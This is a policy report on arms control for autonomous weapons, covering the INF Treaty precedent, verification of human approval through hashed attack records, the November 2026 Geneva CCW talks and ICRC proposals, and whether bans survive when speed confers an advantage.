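Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or not, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two governments removed weapons that had left very little time to decide, without promising anything about who would make decisions or how fast.

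Warning time was only one motive for the treaty. Gorbachev also wanted better relations and lower military spending, and Western European governments wanted the SS-20s gone. The treaty left another short-warning threat in place, because submarines near the coast could still deliver a nuclear warhead in perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. It also came after four years of deployments, which gave the United States something to trade away, so people who favour matching a rival before negotiating can cite it too.

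The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of building a cruise missile with a prohibited range, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built large numbers of such missiles, an example of how hard it is for two countries to keep an agreement that a third can ignore.

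Keeping conventional forces farther apart can give people more time to decide, as the treaty did for nuclear forces. The two patrols in the previous section were 15 km apart, so a missile took 50 seconds to arrive. If their governments agreed to stay 60 km apart, it would take 200 seconds, and each side could check the other's position by radar. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft, and in 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Separation isn't possible everywhere, however, because Seoul can't be moved away from the border and a navy that wants to contest a strait has to sail into it.

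### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

The INF Treaty, like the ABM Treaty, applied to large objects. Its inspectors could count missiles and watch workers cut them up. For 13 years, American inspectors measured what came out of the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They had a scanner to check that containers for a permitted missile did not hold an SS-20, which had a similar first stage.

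A drone that waits for human approval before it attacks can look exactly like one that does not. A crew can change the setting in seconds, so an inspection cannot show whether the drone will still wait for approval later that day. An inspector who reads the code cannot be sure that the army will load the same version in wartime. Governments also have a legitimate reason to keep the code secret, because anyone who knows what an automated gun ignores can design a missile to get past it.

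A drone's hardware sometimes shows that no human is controlling it remotely, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia. But an antenna doesn't prove that a human is choosing the targets, since the drone may still choose its own.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed requiring states to prove afterwards that a person had approved an attack. The weapon would record each attack, including what the operator saw and did. A computer would reduce the record to a short code, called a hash, and the state would send only the hash to an international body. The hash reveals nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash. If someone complained, inspectors could ask for the record and check that it matched the hash.

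Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks, ten of them without human approval. Inspectors who ask for 100 records at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An army could still cheat by leaving attacks out of the records or programming a machine to press the button. The records also cannot show whether the operator was thinking, though approvals every two seconds would give inspectors reason to ask.

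Verification matters most when cheating would bring a large advantage. When the advantage is small, states can tolerate slower and less certain checks. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, restraint was easier to sustain when each side would notice cheating quickly.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The main forum for an agreement is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations transcript.

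Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the convention's review conference in November to go further and start negotiating a binding protocol, with talks to finish by 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. These states argue that the laws of war were not written for machines that select targets.

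Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", and that night it became an "instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

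The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome proof that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws found it disappointing but thought it could have been much worse. The diplomat's assessment seems about right, because the talks will continue but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result.

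Russia says it opposes binding rules because existing law already covers these weapons, and it has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Its delegation also reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules.

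The United States prefers voluntary norms, but earlier in 2026 it and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called governments' position a "prisoner's dilemma" because a less scrupulous enemy could exploit their restraint, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

China says it supports a ban, but on very few weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to switch off, and able to evolve in ways people did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon. China considered other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stayed under human control, including the ability to suspend them at any time, so a swarm with a stop command might be acceptable.

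### What the drafts would do to missile defence

An automatic gun on a ship falls within the draft definition in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), which covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A system still counts if an operator set the target criteria beforehand, or if it destroys only objects. The draft allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but does not specify which. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair described the definition in September as a working one based on capabilities. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even when its crew has set it to wait for approval.

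Falling within the definition does not make a weapon illegal. Under the "two-tier" approach that the ICRC (2026) supports, a treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting the others' targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles. The reasoning is that a missile is always a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers may later carry schoolchildren. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but it was gone by July.

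The ICRC's two proposals would give fairly sensible results for the weapons in this report. Phalanx could keep shooting at missiles, and Sky Sentinel at Gerans. A border gun would need a person to approve each shot at a human being. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would break the rule on targets, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. A swarm that hunts missile launchers could be legal, but only within limits on area and time.

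The ICRC also proposes confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Read literally, this would rule out automatic fire at drones over Kyiv, even though its purpose is to protect civilians. Negotiators could solve this with an exception for defences against incoming weapons, but they would have to say how much falling wreckage is acceptable.

### What Trump and Xi left unwritten

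In the same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

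Even if both governments meant what Bessent said, "involved" could describe a captain who approves every shot or one who switched on automatic mode that morning. China's phrase is no clearer. In its 2022 paper, China also described some weapons as always under human control, and included highly autonomous ones among them. Nobody said whether missile defence was covered, or how either country would check.

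Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower and clearer promise when they met in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also didn't cover the systems that support the decision, such as the software a president relies on to know whether an attack has begun.

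### Do bans fail where speed pays?

History gives some support to the view that states abandon rules that put them at a disadvantage. A 1936 protocol required submarines to bring the crew of a merchant ship to safety before sinking it. This meant surfacing, which left the submarine visible and easy to sink. Germany sank a British passenger liner without warning on the first day of its war with Britain, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule that made ships wait for approval to fire while a missile was seconds away would probably be abandoned just as quickly.

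Bans have done better where armies had little to lose. In 1995, members of the same convention that met in Geneva this November banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Russia, China and the United States have joined the ban. Soldiers could still use lasers to aim, and had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy.

In terms of speed, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks more like the laser ban. As with the border gun, people on foot move slowly enough that waiting five seconds for an operator's approval usually makes little difference. The delay could matter more at close quarters, where a soldier who meets an armed robot in a doorway may shoot first. But the army then loses a robot, which is a much weaker reason to give up human approval than the loss of a ship and its crew.

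Brekelmans's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma fits only if an army gains by breaking the rule when its enemy keeps it. The gain would be large for missile defences, which the drafts do not restrict, but small in speed for attacks on people.

Jamming is a harder objection, because it can stop a drone that needs human approval no matter how much time there is to decide. Fibre-optic cables help, but they do not work at every range or in every forest. Limits on targets can also cause problems. Russian troops in Ukraine often attack on foot or on motorcycles, and a drone allowed to attack only tanks could not be used against them. For these reasons, an army that is short of pilots and about to lose a town might break the rule even if it did not need to react faster.

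If outsiders recovered a drone's computer, as Ukrainian experts did in Zaporizhzhia, they would have some chance of noticing. Encryption would make that harder, and in peacetime there is no wreckage to examine.

States that want binding rules could also stop waiting for consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a majority of the convention's parties, 65 or more, could call a negotiating conference open to all states. Løvold thinks they will have to negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Most countries joined the mine treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving it. They had followed the ban for years even though Russia had not joined, and gave it up when they thought they might have to fight.
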